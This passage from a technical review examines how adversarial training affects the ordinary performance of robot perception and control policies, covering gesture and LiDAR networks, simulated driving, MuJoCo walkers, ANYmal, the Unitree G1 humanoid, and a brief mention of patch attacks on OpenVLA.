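The gesture network is a ResNet50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,825 images to recognise an enabling gesture, a disabling gesture or neither. They trained three versions with FGSM, the one-step attack, and tested each in seven scenarios.

| Budget (colour levels) | Accuracy on attacked training images (%) | Accuracy on clean validation images (%) | Misread gestures in seven scenarios |
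|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7 (no attack) | 98.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 92.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 71.9 | 18 |

At a budget of 2 levels, misreadings that switched the robot on or off occurred in all seven scenarios. Five occurred while the robot moved forward and backward, and four while it should have stayed idle. The rise from 2 such misreadings to 18 is too large to be chance. The equal counts at budgets of 0 and 1 don't show that the milder training was harmless, because a count of 2 is compatible with a true average anywhere between about 0.2 and 7.

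The training accuracies suggest that the gesture network had a different problem from the CIFAR-10 networks of Raghunathan and colleagues, which fitted their training images and then did worse on new ones. The gesture network couldn't fit the attacked training images. About 45% of the images show neither gesture, so a network that always predicted "neither" would score about 45% under any attack. The version trained at 2 levels scored 32.5%. It lost 26.5 points of clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness.

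A likely reason is that Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned only the last few layers, to avoid overfitting. The earlier layers kept the features they had learned from ordinary photographs, and if an attack can already distort those features, retraining the last layers can do little to fix this. Lechner's doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022), gives the same robot results but describes a different procedure, in which a new output layer was trained first and all layers were then adjusted for two passes over the data. Two passes may also be too few to correct the earlier layers' features.

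Better training removes most of the loss of accuracy on the validation images. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained all layers of a ResNet50 at 2 levels. The network kept 98.7% clean validation accuracy, but it scored 76.0% on images from a new place and time, compared with 93.5% after standard training.

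### Safety domains and interval bound propagation

The second network chooses the robot's movements from seven commands: stay, or move forward or backward, each either straight, to the left or to the right. To prevent collisions, Lechner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that it would never choose a forward command when an object was right in front of the robot.

Ordinary adversarial training can't express this requirement, because it only covers small changes to recorded scans. They therefore replaced the neighbourhood of each training example with a safety domain, which is any set of inputs $D_i$ with a prescribed answer $z_i$. The training objective becomes

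$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_i}\mathcal L\big(z_i,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary error on *n* recorded scans, the second is the worst error in each of *k* domains, and λ sets the balance between them. Leaving out the first term and making the domains small neighbourhoods of the training examples gives adversarial training.

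The robot had 240 domains, one for each laser ray that pointed roughly ahead. Each domain contained every scan in which that ray read 20 cm or less and the other readings stayed below a ceiling. The robot had to respond to these scans with any command except the three forward ones. Even one domain contained far more scans than anyone could test, since 540 readings could vary freely at once.

Interval bound propagation covers all of them in a single pass:

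1. Replace each of the 541 readings with its permitted range, such as 0 to 0.2 m for the close ray and 0 to 3 m for the rest.
2. For each weighted sum in the first layer, compute the lowest and highest possible values. The lowest uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight.
3. Apply the activation function to both ends. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero.
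4. Repeat this through all the layers. If some permitted command's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every forward command, no scan in the domain can make the robot move forward.

Training continues until the resulting bound on the worst-case loss falls below a chosen threshold δ. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not track how units' values depend on each other. Suppose two units both pass on the same reading, somewhere between 0 and 0.2, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, and the training has to compensate for them, for instance by making the network respond less to its inputs.

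### Why the robot failed when it moved forward

Lechner and colleagues trained the network on 2,705 scans at four levels of strictness and validated it on another 570. They then had the robot follow a person through seven scenarios.

| Safety level | Close object | Ceiling for other readings | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | – | – | 98.8 | 84.7 | 7 |
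| 1 | Three adjacent rays | 3 m | 99.7 | 76.8 | 5 |
| 2 | One ray | 3 m | 97.1 | 73.4 | 4 |
| 3 | One ray | 4 m | 57.3 | 53.2 | 0 |

The level 3 network probably scored zero because it met its safety requirement by never moving the robot forward, which made it impossible to follow anyone. Lechner and colleagues mention in the 2022 follow-up that the seven commands are equally common in the data. A network that got every "stay" and "backward" scan right but never moved forward would therefore be correct on four sevenths of the scans, or 57.1%. The level 3 network's training accuracy was 57.3%.

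The level 1 and level 2 networks fitted their training scans well, but both still failed on the robot. The level 1 network failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network also failed at a gate. Both failed only while the robot was moving forward.

The shape of the domains probably explains this. In a narrow hallway most readings are below 3 m, so an ordinary scan meets most of the conditions for belonging to a safety domain. It may differ from a forbidden scan only because no ray ahead reads less than 20 cm. The network must output "forward" for the ordinary scan but not for the forbidden one, although as few as one reading in 541 separates them at level 2. A network that responds smoothly to its inputs will tend not to output "forward" for either. In an open room several rays read more than 3 m, which gives the network other evidence that the scan is outside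 the domains. Raising the ceiling to 4 m at level 3 puts more ordinary scans next to a domain and also widens the ranges that interval bound propagation must handle. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

Seven scenarios are too few to establish the smaller losses, though the collapse at level 3 is beyond doubt. If safety training made no difference and two failures fell at random among the 14 runs at levels 0 and 1, both would come from the level 1 network 23% of the time. The same calculation for the three failures at level 2 gives about 10%. The drop in validation accuracy from 84.7% to 76.8% is better evidence of a loss at level 1 than the two failed scenarios.

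The standard network was the most useful and passed every test. Lechner said in written comments for TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* (2021) that his group never saw it crash the robot. But Lechner and colleagues found an altered scan that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead, so an adversary could steer the robot into an obstacle. The networks at levels 1 to 3 are immune to such alterations within their domains.

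A few lines of ordinary code could enforce this rule without changing the network, by blocking forward commands whenever any ray ahead reads less than 20 cm. The guarantee would be at least as strong, since the trained guarantee also applies only to the readings the network receives. It would also cover more cases, because the domains as defined exclude any scan in which another ray reads more than 3 or 4 m. This approach would not work for the gesture network, because nobody can write a simple rule that recognises a gesture from raw pixels.

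### Three kinds of error and a theorem about where they occur

Lechner described to TechTalks two networks that are each wrong 5% of the time, one sporadically and the other several times in a row, where only the second crashes the robot. The 2021 study sorts errors into three kinds, using a threshold η for the loss:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above η whose close neighbours all have a loss below η.
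- A systematic error is a loss above η on every input.
- A conditional error is a region where the average loss is above η, while the average elsewhere is below it.

In his thesis, Lechner replaced the second definition with a ratio, the average loss divided by the largest loss. A value near 1 means the error is spread evenly, and a value near 0 means it is concentrated in one spot. He wrote that a car processing 30 frames per second may be fine if it misses another vehicle in one frame, because the other frames correct the error. But a robot arm that wrongly judges the space below to be free, even once, may drop a heavy object.

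Lechner and colleagues classify the gesture network's errors as transient because they appeared in every scenario. That is plausible, but a count per scenario can't test it because transient errors are defined by comparing neighbouring images. The robot tolerated such errors poorly, since a single misread frame changes its mode. If the errors were isolated, requiring the same gesture in several consecutive frames would have prevented many of the 18.

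They classify the movement network's errors as conditional, and their theorem is meant to explain why. Let *D* be all the safety domains taken together. The theorem states that after safety-domain training

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(y,f_\theta(x))\mid x\in D\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(y,f_\theta(x))\mid x\notin D\big]$$

so the expected loss outside the domains is at least as large as the loss inside. The proof has two steps. Inside a domain, the loss can't exceed the worst case, which training has reduced to δ. Outside, the expected loss is at least the average loss on the training data, on the assumption that networks do no better on new data than on old, and the training loss is in turn assumed to be at least δ.

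The theorem's last assumption is too weak for the proof. It requires the total training loss, ordinary error plus safety term, to be at least δ, but the proof needs the ordinary error alone to be at least δ. With δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, an ordinary error of 0.02 and a safety term of 0.09 add up to 0.11, which satisfies the assumption even though the ordinary error is only a fifth of δ. Assuming instead that the ordinary error is at least δ would repair the proof. That may well hold at level 3, where the network got 43% of its training scans wrong, but it is doubtful at level 1, where the network got 99.7% right, slightly more than the standard network did.

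Even the repaired theorem only compares two regions for the same network. A standard network might also make most of its errors outside *D*, so the inequality cannot show that safety training caused them. Lechner told TechTalks that the theoretical contribution was limited, and his thesis presents the error types without the theorem.

The 2021 study also claims that the errors added by safety training lie within some distance *K* of the edges of the domains, which is closer to what happened on the robot. (The printed inequality places the errors beyond *K*, but the surrounding argument only makes sense if they are within it.) This claim also assumes that training on one input does not affect the network's performance on inputs farther away than *K*, and that retraining a network does not change its expected errors.

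The first of these is hard for a neural network to satisfy, because all inputs pass through the same weights. The level 3 network, which apparently stopped moving forward everywhere, is a counterexample for any small *K*. If *K* can be large, the claim is trivially true, since every scan is then near a domain. The failures at levels 1 and 2 fit the claim and are better evidence for it than the proof is.

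### Crashes in familiar conditions

In a 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues examined whether the 2021 conclusion still held with newer training methods and network designs. In the closed-loop experiment, a network steered a simulated car by predicting the curvature of the road ahead from a camera image of 160 by 48 pixels. The network learned from recordings of a human driver on a test track in summer and winter. The researchers tested it in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recorded drives, and counted a run as a crash if the car left the road.

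They compared five networks. The baseline was a convolutional network with 440,000 parameters, and a larger version had 7.7 million. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had 2.0 million. The other two were versions of the baseline, one with a smoother activation function and one with a stronger penalty on large weights. Both changes had helped robust image classifiers. They trained each network at nine budgets, from 0 to 8 colour levels, against an iterative version of FGSM that splits the budget into several small steps. Each of the 45 resulting policies then drove 100 runs in each of four conditions. The crashes on new recordings from the training seasons, summer and winter, were as follows.

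| Crashes in 200 summer and winter runs | ε = 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 51 | 63 |
| Large convolutional network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 39 |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 9 |
| Baseline, smoother activation | 3 | 5 | 21 | 67 | 103 | 159 |
| Baseline, stronger weight penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 68 | 86 |

At a budget of 1, the nominal loss was too small to measure. Even 200 runs without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to 1.5%, so a loss of about a point could have gone unnoticed. At a budget of 8, the loss was 31.5 points for the baseline, 19.5 for the large network and 4.5 for the transformer. Most of the baseline's crashes happened in winter (51, compared with 12 in summer), although its training included winter.

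The smoother activation function was the worst choice at every budget, with a loss of 78 points at a budget of 8 levels. Earlier research had recommended it because it made image classifiers more robust at about the same accuracy. That result for single images evidently did not hold for a policy that has to steer through a whole run.

### Crashes in autumn and at night

None of the networks had seen autumn or night driving in training. These results are much worse.

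| Crashes in 100 runs | Autumn, ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Night, ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 30 | 85 | 36 | 78 | 87 |
| Large convolutional network | 1 | 14 | 86 | 52 | 90 | 94 |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 43 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 64 |
| Baseline, smoother activation | 1 | 45 | 91 | 71 | 79 | 94 |
| Baseline, stronger weight penalty | 7 | 32 | 87 | 62 | 60 | 95 |

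The five networks together crashed in 2% of autumn runs after standard training and in 33% after adversarial training with a budget of one colour level. In the familiar seasons, summer and winter, the same change raised their crash rate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Anyone who had tested the policies only in those seasons would have concluded that mild adversarial training did almost no harm. Adversarial training also made the same study's gesture classifier only slightly worse on validation images from the original location but much worse on images from a new one.

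The crash counts don't show the cause, but one possible explanation comes from the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training makes a network drop many weak clues and depend on a few strong ones. If the strong clues are tied to the training seasons, such as the colour of the roadside, a change of season could remove them all, while a standard network would still have its many weak clues. That would also explain why a larger network helped in summer and winter but made no difference in autumn at a budget of 8.

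Night driving is a poorer test because the networks with standard training already crashed in 58% of runs, which left less room for the crash rate to rise. It rose to 75% at a budget of 1, mostly because of the two plain convolutional networks. The crash rates of the transformer and the network with the stronger weight penalty hardly changed, and the transformer crashed slightly less often at a budget of 8 than after standard training.

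All of these figures come from one training run per setting. The follow-up reports 435 trained networks. Its gesture and LiDAR experiments, with five random seeds each, account for 390 of them, which leaves one for each of the 45 driving policies. Results could differ widely between training runs. The transformer crashed in 91 autumn runs at a budget of 5 but in 69 at a budget of 6. That gap is about four times its standard error, and it is hard to see why a stronger adversary would have made the car safer. Differences between individual networks are therefore not very reliable. The autumn loss at a budget of 1 is more reliable because it appears in all five networks.

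In the journal version, published under the same title, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2023) conclude that the loss of nominal accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". The driving experiment can't support such a ratio, because none of the car's reported runs included an adversary. To estimate how much robustness the adversarially trained policies gained, researchers would need to run them and the standard policies under the same attacks and count the crashes again.

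## Walking robots trained against corrupted sensors and pushes

A shortage of recorded driving data could explain some of the simulated car's crashes. Walking robots usually learn by reinforcement learning in simulation, where data isn't scarce, so we can use their results to test that explanation.

Most of the experiments use five bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid is a full human figure. The policy reads joint angles, speeds and similar quantities, from 11 numbers for Hopper to 376 for Humanoid, and outputs joint torques. These tasks have no pass mark, so researchers report the return, the total reward over an episode. The reward comes mostly from moving forward and, for every body except HalfCheetah, from staying upright, since a fall ends the episode. Nominal loss here means a drop in return when nothing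 disturbs the robot.

### False readings and the smoothness penalty

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its standard form. (They are a different group from the one behind TRADES.) Their state-adversarial decision process adds a set B(s) to the usual description of reinforcement learning. It contains the false states that an adversary may report when the true state is s. Each time step then goes as follows:

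1. The body is in state s, and the adversary picks a false state ŝ from B(s).
2. The policy sees only ŝ and chooses an action.
3. The simulator applies that action to the true state s and pays out the reward.

In the walking experiments, B(s) allows each reading to be wrong by up to ε after normalisation. With the usual normalisation, an ε of 0.15 is 15% of a reading's standard deviation.

Their main theorem limits how much return the strongest adversary can take from a policy π:

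$$\max_{s}\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the expected return without the adversary, $\tilde V_\pi$ is the expected return under the worst adversary, and $D_{TV}$ is the most that the probability of any set of actions changes when the policy sees ŝ instead of s. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward, where γ is the discount factor. With the common choice of γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two expected returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the policy's action probabilities change by less than about 1%, so it can motivate training but is too loose to be a guarantee.

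The motive leads to a penalty on policies whose actions change when the readings do. For a policy that outputs an average action μ(s) with random variation Σ around it, the penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

Training adds this penalty to the ordinary objective with a weight κ. Like the second term in TRADES, the penalty favours consistent outputs, whether or not they are correct. A policy that ignores its sensors has a penalty of zero. How much ordinary performance the policy keeps therefore depends on κ and on how much the task needs quick reactions to small changes.

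SA-PPO adds this penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO and with the simplest form of adversarial training, which gives the policy sensor readings altered by an attack in half of its training steps. The table shows the undisturbed return before the slash and the return under the strongest of five attacks after it.

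| Body | Standard PPO | PPO, half of steps attacked | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Simple adversarial training destroyed all three policies, which never learned to walk. SA-PPO raised the undisturbed return on every body, by 26% for Humanoid. (A second version of SA-PPO, which uses bounds on the network's output in place of a gradient search, lost 3% on Walker2d and gained on the other two.)

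The gains on Hopper and Humanoid probably come from fewer falls. Over 50 undisturbed episodes, the standard deviation of the Humanoid return was 1,074 for the standard policy and 26 with SA-PPO, which suggests that some of the standard policy's episodes ended early. The standard Walker2d policy was already consistent, with a deviation of 38, and had much less room to improve. The size of the Humanoid gain is uncertain because the standard policy scored 5,648 when random noise corrupted its readings, more than it scored without noise.

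A weak baseline can also make a gain look larger. When the same group added the penalty to DDPG, an older algorithm, the return on Ant without disturbances rose from 1,487 to 2,186, but ordinary PPO reaches more than 5,000 on Ant.

### Training against a learned adversary

The attacks in those tests were weaker than they could have been. Once the policy is fixed, finding the most damaging sequence of false readings is a reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second network to solve it. The strongest earlier attack had nearly stopped a standard HalfCheetah policy, cutting its return from 7,117 to 489. The learned adversary cut the return to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

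Their training method, ATLA, alternates between training the adversary against a fixed policy and training the policy against a fixed adversary, which requires extra simulated steps. Because the true state is hidden from the policy and past readings help to infer it, they also trained policies with a memory (an LSTM network) and combined these with a smoothness penalty like that of SA-PPO. The table again gives undisturbed return and return under the strongest attack.

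| Body | Standard | SA-PPO | ATLA | Standard with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,060 / 784 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,609 / −886 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

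SA-PPO reduced undisturbed return by 49% on HalfCheetah and 25% on Ant. HalfCheetah earns reward mainly for speed and can't end an episode by falling, so it must have been running at roughly half the speed. Its score stayed between 3,028 and 3,632 without an attack and under every attack.

Whether the combined method gains or loses depends on the baseline. It scored 14% lower on Walker2d and 13% lower on HalfCheetah than the standard policy without memory, but 38% and 10% higher than the standard policy with memory. The second comparison is the right one for isolating the adversary's effect, because both policies use the same kind of network. Someone choosing a controller would still compare with the best standard policy, which on those two bodies is the one without memory.

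Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setting and reported the one with median robustness. This is a sound way to pick a typical robust return, but the same agent's undisturbed return may not be typical, so differences of a few per cent in undisturbed return mean little. The penalty weight has a much larger effect. With κ = 1, the largest weight they tried, Hopper's undisturbed return fell to 1,436, less than half that of the standard policy.

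### A newer comparison with the same test for all

Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained 17 agents with each of several methods and reported medians. Pure worst-case training only maximises the policy's return under the strongest adversary. WocaR (worst-case-aware training), which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates the policy's return under the worst attack and trains on that estimate together with a smoothness penalty. Li and colleagues' own method, BAR-PPO, combines ordinary training with training against an adversary that changes the policy's actions as much as possible but does not directly minimise the return.

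| Body | Standard | Pure worst-case | SA-PPO | WocaR | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

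WocaR gained 18% on Hopper but lost 9% on Walker2d, 6% on HalfCheetah and 24% on Ant. BAR-PPO gained on Hopper and Walker2d and lost no more than 7% on either HalfCheetah or Ant. Returns on Hopper again rose and became far more consistent under every method that kept some ordinary training.

SA-PPO lost only 5% on HalfCheetah here, compared with 49% in the 2021 comparison with the same budget. Li and colleagues tuned the penalty weights themselves, and their version kept more speed but scored only 1,443 under attack, compared with 3,028 in 2021. They used a partly different set of attacks, so the scores under attack aren't strictly comparable. A weaker penalty is still the most likely reason for the difference, so a statement such as "SA-PPO halves a robot's speed" applies to one setting of the penalty weight κ.

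Pure worst-case training reduced undisturbed return by 32% to 72%, and on every robot except Walker2d it scored lower under attack than SA-PPO. Its policies look robust only when their return under attack is compared with their own undisturbed return. The Ant policy kept 96% of its return under the worst attack, but its undisturbed return was less than a third of the standard policy's.

### Whether the best policy and the most robust policy can coincide

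Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a state-adversarial decision process need not have an optimal policy. Their counterexample has three states and an adversary that can report some of them as others. The best ordinary policy gets no reward, because the adversary can make each of its choices wrong. A policy that acts at random gets some reward, because it doesn't use the false readings. No policy is best from every state, because raising the value of one state lowers the value of another.

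The theorem is weaker evidence of a conflict between robustness and performance than many later papers took it to be. It uses a demanding definition, under which an optimal policy must be at least as good as every other policy from every state. A trained walker instead maximises its average return over a fixed set of starting positions, and policies can always be ranked by that single number.

In papers from 2024 and 2025, Li's group changed what the adversary may do. They allow only false states in which the best action is the same as in the true state. As Li and colleagues summarise the result, an optimal robust policy then exists and is the ordinary optimal policy π*. A short argument shows why. For any policy π,

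$$\tilde V_\pi(s)\;\le\;V_\pi(s)\;\le\;V_{\pi^*}(s)\;=\;\tilde V_{\pi^*}(s)$$

The first step holds because the adversary can always choose to report the truth, and the second because π* is optimal without an adversary. The last step holds because every permitted false reading still leads π* to the right action. So no policy does better under attack than π*.

This resembles Yang and colleagues' argument about the distance between image classes and has a similar weakness, which is more serious for walking robots. The best joint torque normally varies smoothly with posture. If all postures within a fixed distance ε of each other shared exactly the same best action, one could move from any posture to any other in small steps without changing the best action, and a single torque would be right for the entire gait. With continuous actions and a fixed ε, the condition can hold at most approximately.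 Li and colleagues' experiments use the same fixed budgets as the earlier work, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the robots in their tables.

Even where it applies, the theorem describes only the best possible policy, which training may not find. Gradient methods stop at any policy that small changes can't improve, and Li and colleagues argue that the strongest adversary creates many such stopping points. A robust policy's worst-case return equals its ordinary return, while a fragile policy's worst-case return is far lower. Robust but slow policies are therefore surrounded by fragile ones that score much worse, and training often has to pass through these to reach a better policy. In a small example that Li and colleagues could map completely, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor solution of this kind.

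The best evidence for this explanation comes from their ablation, which added ordinary training to pure worst-case training without changing the adversary. HalfCheetah's undisturbed return rose from 1,412 to 4,997, while its return under attack stayed about the same (1,079 and 1,086). On Hopper and Walker2d, both returns rose. Ant was the only task where robustness fell, with its return under attack dropping from 1,648 to 1,185 as its undisturbed return tripled. If robustness had required low undisturbed returns, adding ordinary training should have lowered robustness on every task. Since data wasn't scarce in either case, most of the loss from pure worst-case training therefore came from the search failing to find better policies. The smaller losses of the better methods, such as BAR-PPO's 7% on Ant, could come from a real conflict between robustness and undisturbed performance, from imperfect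 training or from chance.

### Why a push can help where a false reading hurts

Other adversaries push on the robot's body instead of corrupting its sensors. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a second network learns to apply disturbing forces while the policy learns its task. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the trained agent performed better and was more robust to changes in mass or friction. Those results measure reward in simulated tasks and don't establish how fast or efficiently a physical robot would walk.

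A simple balancing problem shows why the two kinds of adversary can have opposite effects. Suppose a robot leans by x degrees, the correct torque is kx, and the policy multiplies its sensor reading by a gain g between 0 and k. If the reading can be wrong by up to ε, the largest error in the torque is

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\big|g(x+\delta)-kx\big|=(k-g)\,|x|+g\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose the average lean is 2° and ε is 3°. Trusting the sensor (g = k) gives an average worst-case error of 3k, and ignoring it (g = 0) gives 2k. Adversarial training would therefore pick the policy that ignores the sensor, which has an average error of 2k even when the sensor is working correctly. The standard policy has no error in that case. If the average lean were 5°, trusting the sensor would give the lower worst-case error, so adversarial training would cause no loss.

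If the adversary instead pushes the robot, the lean really changes to x + δ. The sensor measures the new lean correctly, and g = k gives the right torque however hard the push, so the policy doesn't have to compromise. It also trains on large leans that are rare in undisturbed training, which helps when the robot stumbles on its own. Real policies have many sensors and can respond in more complicated ways, but they can still distinguish the situation that follows a push, whereas a false reading makes two situations that need different actions look the same.

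A walking policy can't tell in advance whether a push is coming, so any precaution it takes also slows the robot in episodes without one. Suppose a fast gait earns 10 points in an undisturbed episode and 0 in an attacked one, while a careful gait earns 8 and 6. The fast gait has the higher average as long as fewer than a quarter of episodes include an attack. If 5% do, it averages 9.5 points and the careful gait averages 7.9. An adversary that attacks in every episode would make the careful gait the better choice by far, and the robot would give up a fifth of its undisturbed reward.

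### A quadruped with rare attacks

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, kept the share of attacks low for this reason. They used the four-legged robot ANYmal and a controller that had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in underground environments. The controller's original training had used domain randomisation, which varies noise, pushes and physical properties at random.

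Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, falsify the measured orientation by up to 3° and apply up to 15 N to each foot. No single one of these attacks was enough to make the robot fall, but any two together were. They rewarded this adversary for causing falls. In tests with a simpler controller, they rewarded an adversary only for lowering the policy's reward, and it caused poor speed tracking and high torques but no falls.

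They then fine-tuned the controller, with a 5% probability of it facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. A newly trained adversary could no longer make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. They also measured ordinary walking before and after fine-tuning.

| Terrain | Change in average joint torque (Nm) | Change in speed-tracking error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.42 | +0.002 |
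| Rough | −1.76 | −0.006 |
| Stairs | +0.26 | +0.008 |
| Random stones | −0.26 | +0.006 |

Shi and colleagues found no significant change in tracking. The largest increase in error, 0.008 m/s, would be 1.6% of a walking speed of 0.5 m/s. Torque, which is the closest any of the legged-robot studies discussed here came to measuring energy use, rose on two terrains and fell on the other two. It is an imperfect substitute because mechanical power is torque multiplied by joint speed.

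The adversarially fine-tuned controller is compared with the same controller before fine-tuning, not with one given equal extra training without an adversary. The baseline had also already trained with random disturbances, so the comparison doesn't measure any loss caused by domain randomisation.

### A humanoid with selective attacks

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The adversary can alter both the policy's sensor readings and the motors' actions. At each time step it can either attack, which incurs a penalty λ, or stay inactive. It is mostly inactive on flat ground and attacks when the robot is about to step onto stairs.

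In simulation with nothing disturbing the robot, the adversarially trained policy had an average error of 0.195 m/s in following a commanded speed, compared with 0.206 m/s for a policy trained under domain randomisation with the same range of disturbances. Its turning accuracy and stability were also slightly better. Under the learned attack, it survived 95.7% of runs, while the domain-randomised policy survived none.

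These figures show that training against a selective adversary is at least as good for ordinary walking as training with random disturbances. They don't show how much ordinary performance is lost relative to standard training, because the baseline policy was trained with random disturbances. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy without disturbances but left it out of their comparison of undisturbed tracking. Their metrics don't include energy use.

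A further experiment does show a loss. Policies were trained at four levels of attack strength, against either the selective adversary or one that attacks at every step, and then tested undisturbed. Performance fell as the training attacks grew stronger. It fell more slowly with the selective adversary, while with the constant one it dropped below that of policies trained with domain randomisation. The paper's explanation is that a policy under constant attack learns to recognise the attack and moves defensively all the time, which protects it without fixing its particular weaknesses. Too few attacks didn't work either. For whole-body motion, results were best at a penalty of about λ = 0.1 and got worse above and below that value.

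On the physical robot, each policy had 20 attempts at each of five terrains, with no artificial attack.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation (%) | Selective adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55 | 90 |
| Stairs | 45 | 85 |
| Gravel | 70 | 90 |
| Sand | 70 | 90 |
| Grass | 80 | 95 |

Over all terrains, successes rose from 64 in 100 to 90 in 100 with adversarial training, a difference much too large to be chance. On grass alone they rose from 16 to 19, which could easily be chance. For a robot that has to climb stairs, success across these terrains is ordinary task success, and adversarial training improved it considerably here. Simulated training never matches the real world exactly, so even an "undisturbed" physical robot has to deal with wrong readings and unexpected contacts.

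Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Keep On Going*, which appears to be a later version of the same work, claim a 40% improvement in terrain traversal and a 32% reduction in tracking error. The abstract doesn't name the baseline for either. If the terrain figure comes from trials like those above, it is probably a relative gain, since 90 is 41% more than 64. In percentage points the improvement would then be 26. (The gain on stairs alone happens to be 40 points.)

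### Disturbed actions and on–off control

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) found a clear loss of ordinary performance when policies were trained against an adversary that changes motor commands. The argument about pushes would suggest only a small loss, since the policy still sees the true result of each changed command and can correct it at the next step. The paper used simple simulated robots that drive to a series of goals, and an adversary that adds to the motor commands to steer them somewhere else. Adversarial training raised the number of goals reached under attack from 0.96 to 5.72 per episode, but lowered the number reached without an attack from 11.5 to 9.44, or by 18%. The paper's conclusion calls the undisturbed performance "comparable", which understates the loss.

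The training worked for three of five random seeds when it started from a finished policy. Policies trained against the adversary from the start never became robust. Lee and colleagues suspect that too strong an adversary leaves the policy with almost no successful attempts to learn from. The same may have happened to the walkers that collapsed under simple adversarial training. The quadruped and humanoid studies both avoided the problem by starting with a policy that could already walk.

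The successfully hardened policies had switched to driving the motors at full power, forward or in reverse, much of the time. This makes them harder to steer off course, but Lee and colleagues warn that it would wear out real machinery through friction and fatigue. Counting the goals reached doesn't measure that wear. SA-PPO encourages the opposite behavior, since a policy that jumps between full forward and full reverse can change its action completely after a small error in a sensor reading. A robot that has to withstand both kinds of disturbance therefore can't simply combine the two behaviors.

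## OpenVLA with a visual encoder hardened against patches

A printed patch in the camera's view can make OpenVLA fail nearly every LIBERO task. Xu and colleagues tried to fix this by retraining only its visual encoder. They tested the hardened policy with and without patches, so their results directly measure any loss of ordinary task success.

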